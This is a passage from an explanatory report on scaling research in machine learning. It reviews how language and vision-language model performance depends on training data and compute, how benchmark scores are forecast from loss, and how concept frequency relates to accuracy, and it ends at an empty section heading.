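| Share of the accuracy reached with all the data | Share of the data needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | 8 hours |
| 90% | 29% | 32 hours |
| 95% | 56% | 60 hours |
| 100% | 100% | 123 hours |

In the results reported by Wiegand and colleagues, each doubling of the training data adds about 5 points, a logarithmic return with no sign of a plateau over this range. Going from 7% to 29% of the data is about two doublings and adds 10 points, going from 29% to 56% is nearly one doubling and adds 5, and the last step is a little less than a doubling and adds 5 more. Wiegand and colleagues describe the gains as quickly saturating and suggest that small laboratories stop early. That advice can be right for someone with one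 graphics chip, because the amount of data needed for each additional point still rises steeply.

In this version, a set twice as large also got twice as many training steps, so the table shows the combined effect of data and compute. In the second version, every set got the same number of steps. Accuracy again improved at first, but the largest sets no longer brought consistent gains. The team saw a similar pattern on a collection of Wikipedia articles. New text seems to help only if the model also gets enough training steps to learn from it. The model is tiny and most of its parameters are frozen, so the percentages will not carry over to a large language model. The distinction between data and steps still applies at any size.

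### Why the loss follows a power law

One explanation is that language contains a few common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, and that the rare ones take the most data to learn. Hutter's memorising learner works this way. Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real training by recording the loss on individual tokens of the validation text. The loss on a typical token stays high for a while, falls sharply over a short stretch of training, and then levels off, rather than following a power law. The drops differ mainly in when they happen, with many early in training and fewer and fewer later. Their timing alone nearly reproduces the shape of the overall loss curve.

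The order is roughly as expected. Common tokens come before rare ones, and tokens predictable from the last few words come before those that depend on hundreds of earlier tokens. General web text comes before mathematics, and code comes last.

The overall loss is the average over tokens, so a close match is partly guaranteed once the curves for single tokens fit well. A test on artificial data is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common. The model learned the short ones first and the long ones last. Because of this mix of easy and hard examples, its average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law.

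None of this predicts how steep the curve will be for a given body of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent from two measurable properties of the text:

1. The next token gets easier to predict as more of the preceding text is known. With n preceding tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty shrinks as n^(−p).
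2. Tokens that are further apart are less closely related. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−q).
3. A sample of D tokens measures any correlation with a random error proportional to 1/√D. Correlations weaker than this error are invisible, so the model can use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2q)).
4. Putting that distance into the first property gives an avoidable loss proportional to D^(−p/(2q)).

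On this account, more data helps mainly because the model can use text from further back. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, p is 0.325 and q is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data lets a model use text from 3.7 times further back and removes 35% of the avoidable loss. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small Transformers on both collections, and the measured curves agreed with these values over most of the range tested.

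The result is impressive because the formula has no constant fitted to the learning curve, but its inputs are less independent than they sound. Nobody can measure p by counting long passages, since almost all of them are unique. The team instead estimated it from the losses of trained models, though other kinds of model gave similar values. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, and the theory is untested on trillions of training tokens. Both exponents are well below Epoch AI's 0.366. The datasets differ, and the team fitted its power laws without a separate irreducible loss, which may explain part of the gap. Lavie and colleagues caution that scaling exponents are not universal and can depend on how developers prepare the data.

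Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the power law has to come from the data. They trained two-layer Transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The frequencies of patterns in these data don't follow a power law. The loss still followed a power law in the amount of data, with an average squared error 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve. Even estimating fixed probabilities by counting gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, which is a power law in the amount of data, D.

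The same team then moved step by step from artificial sequences based on pairs of English tokens to real text. The exponent for model size fell by about half, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. This is some evidence against the theory that the long-range structure of language determines the return on data, though all these models were very small. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* also focuses on general features such as softmax, the step that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, rather than the details of the text. It derives an exponent of one third for model size, close to Epoch AI's 0.348, and argues that the quality of data and the number of training steps limit language models more than the amount of data does. Wiegand and colleagues' second experiment fits that view.

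If the mix of patterns in the data shapes the curve, developers can change the curve by changing the mix. Wang and colleagues gave more weight in training to passages with many tokens that a small model was about to learn, and validation loss fell 11% faster. In another run, on 5 billion tokens, they kept adjusting this weighting as the model learned. The speed-up settled at about 1.12-fold, and a constant speed-up does not stop returns from diminishing.

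## From lower prediction error to higher benchmark scores

A faster fall in validation loss is worth paying for only if the model also gets better at tasks. Premise 2 is that models do get better at tasks as loss falls, and regularly enough that researchers can use small training runs to predict the benchmark scores of larger ones.

### The two-stage method

Researchers usually make such a prediction in two stages. They first train a series of small models and fit a curve that relates the training budget to the loss on a benchmark's correct answers. This loss covers only the tokens of the right answer, with the question as context. They then fit a second curve that converts this loss into accuracy, the percentage of questions that a model gets right. To forecast a large model's score, they estimate its loss from the first curve and use the second to convert that loss into accuracy.

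The second curve is usually a logistic function, which has the shape of an S:

accuracy = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss on the correct answers, f is the floor and c is the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. The floor is 25% for four-option questions, the accuracy expected from guessing. The ceiling is 100%, or a little less if the answer key contains mistakes. The next table uses invented values of 5 for k and 1.2 for L₀, and a loss that falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute.

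| Training compute | Loss on correct answers | Accuracy | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.00 | 26.3% | – |
| 10× | 1.60 | 33.9% | 7.6 |
| 100× | 1.28 | 55.1% | 21.2 |
| 1,000× | 1.02 | 78.0% | 22.9 |
| 10,000× | 0.82 | 90.3% | 12.3 |
| 100,000× | 0.66 | 95.4% | 5.1 |

The loss changes in the same way from each row to the next, while the gain in accuracy varies more than fourfold. A reader who saw only the first two rows might think that scale barely helps on this test. Extending the gain between the third and fourth rows in a straight line would give a score above 100% in the fifth.

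In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tried the method on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They trained 255 models with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations each and fitted the second curve to these and one larger model. The curve then predicted accuracy from MMLU loss for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, three model families from other developers that were not used in the fit.

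MMLU scores were known for jumping unpredictably, and Held and colleagues attribute much of this to how testers pose the questions. When the model had to answer with a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When testers instead scored the text of each answer as a continuation of the question, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. With a compromise format that lists the options and scores letter and text together, compute explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%. Some of the irregularity in published scores may therefore come from the test format.

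### How multiple-choice scoring hides progress

A year earlier, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, had followed individual questions through the scoring process. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The scoring goes like this:

1. Take the model's loss on the correct answer and convert it into a probability.
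2. Divide that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct answer's share.
3. Award the mark if the correct answer has the largest share.

For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the probability from the first step had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. After the second step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the third step weakened the correlation further. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability, did not restore it.

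A model's loss on the right answer doesn't determine its benchmark score, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model is marked correct. If the 0.6 is all on one wrong option, the model is marked wrong, even though its loss on the right answer is the same.

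Lower prediction error can even come with a lower score. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest on words that are not among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 0.10 and one wrong option 0.12. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 2.3, but the score on the question drops from one to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, presumably because a better model can predict what sort of answer fits. They point out that, unlike ordinary measurement noise, these shifts do not cancel out over many questions.

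### Sudden jumps

Tests that demand an exact written answer can produce even sharper bends in the score curve. Scores stay low for a long time and then rise quickly, even when the model improves steadily on single tokens. If the answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7, the whole answer is right only 2.8% of the time. At 0.9 per token the figure is 35%, and at 0.97 it is 74%.

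The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the dispute over such "emergent abilities", which seem absent in smaller models and appear suddenly past some size. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that they might be an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, since the loss and single-token probabilities improve smoothly in the same models.

That explanation covers some jumps but probably not all. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports behaviours that swing back and forth during pretraining even when scored by probability, so a harsh marking rule cannot be the cause. The same models' performance on ten common datasets stayed stable. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that altering a few attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pick out which earlier tokens to use, made a model show a capability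 earlier than it would have on its own. This suggests that a capability can depend on a small component that the model either has or lacks.

A model's abilities can make real jumps while its loss curve stays smooth. The same paper discusses the hypothesis that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time, and that their sum looks smooth. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in the loss on single tokens. If it also holds for tasks, the average score over many tasks should be much easier to predict than the score on any one of them.

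### Seventeen tasks together and 46 tasks one by one

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text and other material. They related the error rate on tasks to the loss L on held-out web text by

error = ε − h × e^(−γL)

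where ε, h and γ are constants fitted to the smaller runs. Chained to a formula for loss, this gave a forecast for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, from experiments with about a twentieth of its compute. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the actual error rate. If a model fails on 30% of questions and the forecast was 33%, the miss is 10%.

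| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

ARC-Easy contains easier science questions, and in HellaSwag models choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. Forecasts of the average score across tasks are excellent, even though forecasts for single tasks are often useless. This is because forecasts that are too high partly cancel those that are too low, and because the tasks start to improve at different points, so the average changes more smoothly.

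The 0.05% figure is partly due to luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit, the prediction was off by 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping only those on which a small model already scored at least ten points above guessing.

Lourie and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2025, taking each of the 46 tasks separately. They checked whether the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, as the loss fell, the score got worse, rose and then dropped, scattered widely, showed no trend, or suddenly shot up. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about scaling from largely the same models because one averages a favourable selection of tasks and the other counts every task once.

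Counting every task is the right test for someone who cares about a particular skill, but 39% may be too pessimistic for larger models. On some of the 46 tasks, including MMLU, the models tested were still close to guessing, where the S-curve is flat. This can hide a trend, as with the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ. Its scores showed no trend in a second set of models that Lourie and colleagues examined, which covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend appeared in Gadre and colleagues' wider range.

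Small changes in setup also altered the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a smooth curve in the second set. Both sets included models trained on the same web text, but the experiments differed in model design, question format and number of answer options.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which training data appears to produce better scores at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, and tested both on questions about a conversation. At the same loss, the RedPajama models scored better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on computer code. The test scores were the same in both comparisons, so the ranking reversed only because the text used to measure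 loss changed. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better measurement methods could make such predictions reliable.

### Predicting scores directly from the training budget

One candidate for a better method drops the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, fit accuracy Q to training compute C with

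−ln Q = A / Cᵃ

where A and a are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero: on a four-option test, 62.5% is halfway from 25% to 100% and becomes 50%.

The formula produces an S-shaped curve without a separate logistic function. If a is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln Q, so the new score is the square root of the old one. A model at 6% would go to 25%, then to 50%, 71%, 84% and 92% with further tenfold increases, so the gains grow at first and then shrink.

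The team did 130 training runs, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of data, and scored the models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The direct formula's error was about a third of that of two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small runs better, but errors in the predicted loss grew when the second curve converted it into a score.

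A second formula from the same paper bears directly on adding data alone. It splits the budget into parameters N and tokens D:

−ln Q = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

This formula has the same form as the Chinchilla formula but leaves out the irreducible loss, because Krajewski and colleagues assume that an unlimited model could answer everything. If N is fixed and the first term is 0.1, the score cannot exceed e^(−0.1), or about 90%, however much text the model is trained on. The team held back the runs that used the most compute or had the most tokens per parameter, and the formula's predictions for these were off by 1.8 points on average.

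These results are the best evidence for premise 2 on single tasks, but they cover only a small increase in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for frontier models grows fivefold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is a little over a year of growth. The largest run used only about an eighth of the compute of GPT-3. The team also ignored runs that scored less than five points above guessing, because scores that low fluctuate too much. The method can therefore extrapolate a rise that has begun, but it cannot predict when a flat curve will start to rise. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that nobody had tested earlier laws of this kind on hard reasoning benchmarks such as graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

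The law also changes with the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the formula still fitted eight general tasks, but scores on code and mathematics were no better than guessing. More C4 text would have helped little with those two subjects, at least at the scales they tried.

### What the average loss leaves out

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that scores on some of 66 tasks rose steadily with scale, while others levelled off or fell. They doubted that one family of curves could describe all of these patterns, so they trained a small neural network instead of fitting a simple formula. The network forecasts the rest of a training run from its first fifth, using the scores so far and the probability that the model being trained assigns to each of 256,000 words of held-out text.

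Its forecasts missed by 1.99 points on average, against 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves had an advantage because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss instead of a forecast, so all of their error came from converting loss into a score. Their error was about four times as large on model families that differed from the training examples in data, size and design as on familiar ones.

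Part of the network's advantage comes from receiving the loss on each word rather than only the average. Two models can have the same average loss while one is mediocre everywhere and the other is excellent on some text and poor on the rest. Versions that received only the average loss, or no loss at all, did worse. Even the full network had trouble with BoolQ, where its predictions missed by 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the average score from past runs.

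This result is useful to a developer in the middle of a training run. It only partly supports premise 2, because the network needs the early part of the large run as input. A company deciding whether a run is worth starting does not yet have that input.

### When more pretraining makes the finished model worse

All these predictions are for models that have only been pretrained, but the models people use have also been post-trained. Gadre and colleagues left open whether very long pretraining still helps after post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found a case in which it does harm in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

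Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining, and trained each one further to follow instructions. Before this extra training, the versions pretrained on more text did better on every test. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on half as much text. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

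The saved versions also differed in their learning rate, which the developers had lowered over the run, so the team repeated the experiment with much smaller models that had all completed their learning-rate schedules. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, and it damaged a model's predictions more the longer the model had trained. At first the model improves faster than it becomes fragile, so more data helps even with the noise added. Past some point the fragility grows faster, and the loss with noise starts to rise. Post-training also changes the parameters, and in many of the team's tests it had the same effect. Gentler post-training reduces the damage but can leave the model worse at its new task.

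It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Springer and colleagues found no such harm in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the harm in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is much closer to the OLMo-1B figure.

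Later work suggests that the training method is a large part of the problem. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the fragility to lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model at a "sharp" point, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss a lot. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a pretraining method that steers models toward flatter points. In a model with 60 million parameters, later training on code raised the loss on general text by 0.1, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary method, for the same performance on code. Several kinds of post-training did more harm to ordinarily pretrained models once their pretraining loss had fallen far enough, while models pretrained with the flatter method kept improving over the whole range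 of pretraining loss.

Watts and colleagues also applied the method to a billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After a short extra stage of pretraining, the model forgot 31% less when they trained it on mathematics. The flatter models often had a slightly higher pretraining loss than the ordinary ones, so a developer choosing by loss alone would have picked the model that performed worse after post-training.

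### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss tracks ability much more closely when the pretraining data stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers of nine benchmarks, then changed one part of the training at a time. They measured loss per byte of text instead of per token so that they could compare models with different tokenizers.

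Models trained on the same data lay on nearly the same curve. Model size and training settings made almost no difference, and even replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, moved the curve only slightly. Changing the training data moved it a lot, and even removing duplicates from a dataset shifted it visibly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data with similar loss will perform about equally well on tasks.

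They measured that performance as loss, though, and much of the regularity disappears when loss is translated into accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the loss of one Mamba model followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and benchmark scores the "perplexity–capability correspondence". To test it, they trained two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they rescale the signals between layers, and measured their accuracy on a few tasks easy enough for small models. Accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both versions. This is a modest check, because the models had at most 134 million parameters.

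Lourie and Cho had also worked on the count of 39%, and the two findings are compatible. Models with equal loss can have equal scores even if nobody could have predicted those scores from smaller models. A researcher can therefore judge a new network design by its loss, without forecasting the test score that a given loss will produce. This correspondence no longer holds when the data changes, and models with nearly equal loss can then differ substantially in what they can do.

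Premise 2 is therefore best supported when a developer adds more text from the same sources and judges the result by an average over many tasks. Adding a trillion tokens of code to a collection of web pages changes the kind of data as well as the amount. The old curve relating loss to scores may then no longer apply, and the developer has to measure the scores again.

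## How often a model must see a thing to do well on it

A collection of 400 million captioned pictures may contain fewer than a hundred of a particular bird species. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's performance on a concept depends on concept frequency, the number of training examples that contain that concept. People often cite the paper as proof that AI needs exponentially more data. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without any examples made for that task. The team suspected that models which seemed to do this had already seen the relevant concepts many times during pretraining.

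### Counting 4,029 concepts

The study tested 10 CLIP models, which match images with captions, and 24 image generators such as Stable Diffusion. To classify a photo, a CLIP model compares it with the name of every possible class and picks the closest match. The CLIP models had trained on four datasets of images and captions from the web, ranging from about 3 million pairs to about 400 million in the largest, LAION-400M. A fifth dataset, LAION-Aesthetics, represented the generators' training data.

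The 4,029 concepts come from 27 test sets. For the 17 classification tests they are the class names, such as "tench" or "churro". For two tests of matching images with captions and eight sets of prompts for image generators, they are the nouns in the text. The team counted each concept in three steps:

1. A program reduces the nouns in every caption to their basic form and lists the captions that contain each one. For a name of several words, it keeps the captions that contain all of them.
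2. An image-tagging model, RAM++, checks which of the concepts appear in each picture. It counts a concept only if it gives it a probability of at least 0.7.
3. The concept frequency is the number of pairs that pass both checks.

Both checks are useful because captions often don't describe their pictures. The caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a dataset from the photo site Flickr. When people checked 200 random pairs from each dataset, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched, respectively.

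### Accuracy rises with the logarithm of the count

The next table shows the average classification accuracy of one CLIP design, ViT-B/16, after training on each dataset. The columns group the concepts by frequency.

| Training dataset | 0 examples | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
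| YFCC-15M | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

From the second column to the last, each tenfold increase in examples goes with 6 to 10 more points on average. Scores therefore rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, which is what the title means by "exponential data". At LAION-400M's rate of about 6 points per tenfold increase, a concept that scores 10 points higher than another has roughly 40 times as many examples. The gains don't shrink over this range, and for LAION-400M the last step is the largest.

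In the paper's charts, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of frequency is 0.98 and 0.99 for two models trained on LAION-400M, and 0.83 and 0.93 for two trained on CC-12M. For matching images with captions, it is 0.97 for a LAION-400M model and reaches 1.00 on smaller datasets. Each point on these charts is an average over many concepts of similar frequency. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so a high correlation doesn't mean that frequency nearly determines a single concept's score.

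Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied individual classes from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. They found that a class's frequency in the training data affected CLIP models less than conventional classifiers, and that its link with accuracy weakened as the training data grew. They suggest that common classes can dominate a conventional classifier because it always chooses among all the classes, whereas CLIP learns by matching pictures and captions in one small batch at a time, and most of the common classes are absent from any given batch.

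The trend also fails to hold in the two smallest datasets, where accuracy dips for some concepts with more than 10,000 examples. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of the most common words are ambiguous, such as "watch" and "bear", or very broad, such as "dog".

The evidence on image generators is weaker. The main chart plots frequency against an aesthetics score, a program's estimate of how attractive a picture is, so a picture of the wrong bird can still score well. The team also used an automatic score of how well each picture fits its prompt, but a CLIP model computes that score, and CLIP models are worse at rare concepts. Existing human ratings showed no consistent trend.

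The team therefore ran its own small test on public figures. Stable Diffusion drew "headshots" of 360 people whose names appeared in the training captions, and six volunteers compared the results with real photos. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the name appeared. This is better evidence because it tests whether the picture is right, though it covers only one generator and six judges. Faces are also an extreme case, because a model can't work out what a person looks like from their name, as it might roughly do for a red-necked grebe.

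### Two controls and a test of rare concepts

Accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in two control experiments. The first tested whether models do well on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. The team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a 200-million-pair version of LAION and analysed a model trained on the rest. Its scores fell a lot, but the trend remained. The trend also appeared in the second control, which used a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions, whose mix of concepts differs from that of the web.

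The researchers then built a test called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, such as the Tibetan mastiff, the Airbus A310 and eggnog. Half of the concepts had fewer than 100 examples in that dataset. The team collected pictures posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with the training data, and tested 40 models. All 40 did worse on this test than on ImageNet. The weakest models scored under 4%, compared with 17% to 20% on ImageNet, and the best scored 71.9%, compared with 83.4%.

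Rarity may not be the only reason for this gap. Many of the 290 concepts are bird species or aircraft variants that look much alike, and a model would probably confuse them more often than cats and lorries even if it had seen all of them equally often. The same problem affects the main result, since rare things tend to be specialised, and neither control deals with it.

### Rare facts in language models

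*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of language models, did test whether rare questions are simply harder. For factual questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, which is again roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase.

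Unlike the models, people who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest related documents, so the rare questions were not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relevant documents caused the better performance. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. The deletions removed about 30% of the dataset. The second model did much worse on questions that had once had many relevant documents. It had little accuracy to lose on questions with few, because the first model had also done badly on them. The experiment shows that the documents matter, but because it removed all of them at once, it cannot confirm that each tenfold increase brings the same gain.

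The team did not expect much from more data of the same kind. At BLOOM's rate, five times the data would add about 7 points. A different dataset would not help much either, because the same facts were common or rare in all five that they compared. Larger models did better on rare facts, but their accuracy on these facts also rose only with the logarithm of model size. If that trend held, matching human accuracy would take a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM. The models tested covered only a 300-fold range of sizes, so this figure is best read as a sign that accuracy rose slowly with size.

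Putting the right Wikipedia passage into the prompt worked much better, and the models no longer struggled with rare facts. Even a simple keyword search, which sometimes found the wrong passage, helped most on questions about rare facts. A chatbot with a search tool can therefore answer questions that its pretraining covered poorly.

Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has improved average performance but that failures persist on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites similar findings on factual knowledge from several groups and provides a test of commonsense reasoning about obscure people and things.

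### Enlarging the whole dataset

All of these trends compare common things with rare things inside one dataset. Using them to predict the effect of a larger dataset means assuming that a concept with ten times the examples will score as well as concepts that were already ten times as common. The table of CLIP results shows that scores depend on much more than the number of examples. Concepts with 1 to 10 examples averaged 12% after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. For concepts with no recorded examples, the averages were 4% and 52%.

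Some of this difference comes from the counting method, which misses examples, and some arises because different concepts are rare in different datasets. LAION-400M's captions also match their pictures more often. But part of the difference probably comes from general learning, since a model that has seen many other birds needs fewer pictures of a new kind.

Three CLIP designs among the 40 models were trained on both LAION-400M and LAION-2B, a web collection about five times larger. The logarithmic trend of about 6 points per tenfold increase in data predicts a gain of about 4 points. The gains were 2.5 to 6.3 points on ImageNet and 4.4 to 8.9 on *Let It Wag!*. The prediction is about the right size here, although the rare concepts gained more than the common ones, and the models may also have differed in how long they trained.

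Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of more data directly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models that match images with text on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, with the smaller two drawn at random from the largest. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so models trained on the smallest collection went through it 100 times, while those trained on the largest went through it once. The table gives the accuracy for their largest model size.

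| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| Finding the picture for a caption (COCO) | 35.1% | 39.7% | 40.7% |
| Recognising landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Locating photos of household life (Dollar Street) | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made no statistically significant difference on the usual benchmarks, which mostly show Western subjects. On Dollar Street, which has photos from homes around the world, each tenfold increase in data added more than 5 points. Scores for recognizing landmarks flattened, so more data doesn't help equally on all tests of cultural variety. Performance also improved in languages that are rare on the web, such as Telugu.

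The same extra data can therefore raise scores on one test and barely change them on another. A larger crawl adds little about things the smaller one already covered thousands of times, but it adds examples of rare ones. The experiment kept compute fixed, so it measures the value of new pairs over repeated ones and excludes any gain from longer training. The result also concerns recognition; when the team built its models into PaliGemma, which writes text about images, average scores barely changed (73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 for the three sizes).

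### Changing the mix instead of the amount

If a dataset lacks examples of rare things, a developer can add only those. Suppose each of the 290 *Let It Wag!* concepts has 100 examples in LAION-400M, and scores rise 6 points with each tenfold increase in examples. Raising each score by 10 points would then take about 4,000 examples of each concept, or 1.2 million pictures in all, which is 0.3% of the dataset. Getting the same examples by enlarging the whole crawl would take about 16 billion pairs. Returns are logarithmic in both cases, but adding only the rare examples takes less than one ten-thousandth as much data. The estimate assumes that new pictures of an A310, for example, would help as much as the trend across concepts implies, and that developers can find them.

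Experiments with existing data suggest that the approach works. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted training pictures into 50,000 groups of similar images, some with over a million pictures and others with fewer than a thousand. On each pass, they drew a fresh sample from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2, so a group 1,000 times larger supplied only about four times as many examples.

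With the same number of training examples, accuracy on *Let It Wag!* rose from 36.2% under random sampling to 46.5%, and on ImageNet from 66.2% to 69.2%. The gain on rare concepts is larger than the gain any of the three designs got from moving to LAION-2B. In a smaller trial, making all groups equal worked slightly worse than the power of 0.2, so some extra weight on common subjects helps.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found a similar result with languages. They took seven rare languages that each made up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the training data and raised each one's share to 1%. This clearly improved the scores for those languages and had little effect on the scores for common ones.

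Perfect balance is not achievable, though. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that even datasets built with balanced sampling remain heavily uneven. One reason, according to conference slides by Udandarao and colleagues, is that concepts appear together in pictures, so adding pictures of woodpeckers also adds trees.

### Image generators and unusual combinations

The 4,029 concepts are all single things, but people often ask image generators for combinations. *RADIANCE* (2026) discusses prompts such as a dolphin with thorns. A generator that can draw both dolphins and thorns may still produce an ordinary dolphin, because the usual appearance of dolphins in the training data overrides the request. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes failures on "a toad cheerleading" to a similar bias and proposes a way to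 counter it during generation.

More pictures of dolphins would not help with the first prompt and might make the bias worse. *World-To-Image* (2025) instead uses a software agent that looks up reference images and rewrites the prompt. It reports strong gains on new concepts and concludes that pretrained generators can often show them when given the right input. These findings limit the frequency result, because a model may fail on a rare request for reasons other than too few training examples. All three methods are for still images, so they don't show how the trend applies to video.

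### Whether the paper shows that AI has peaked

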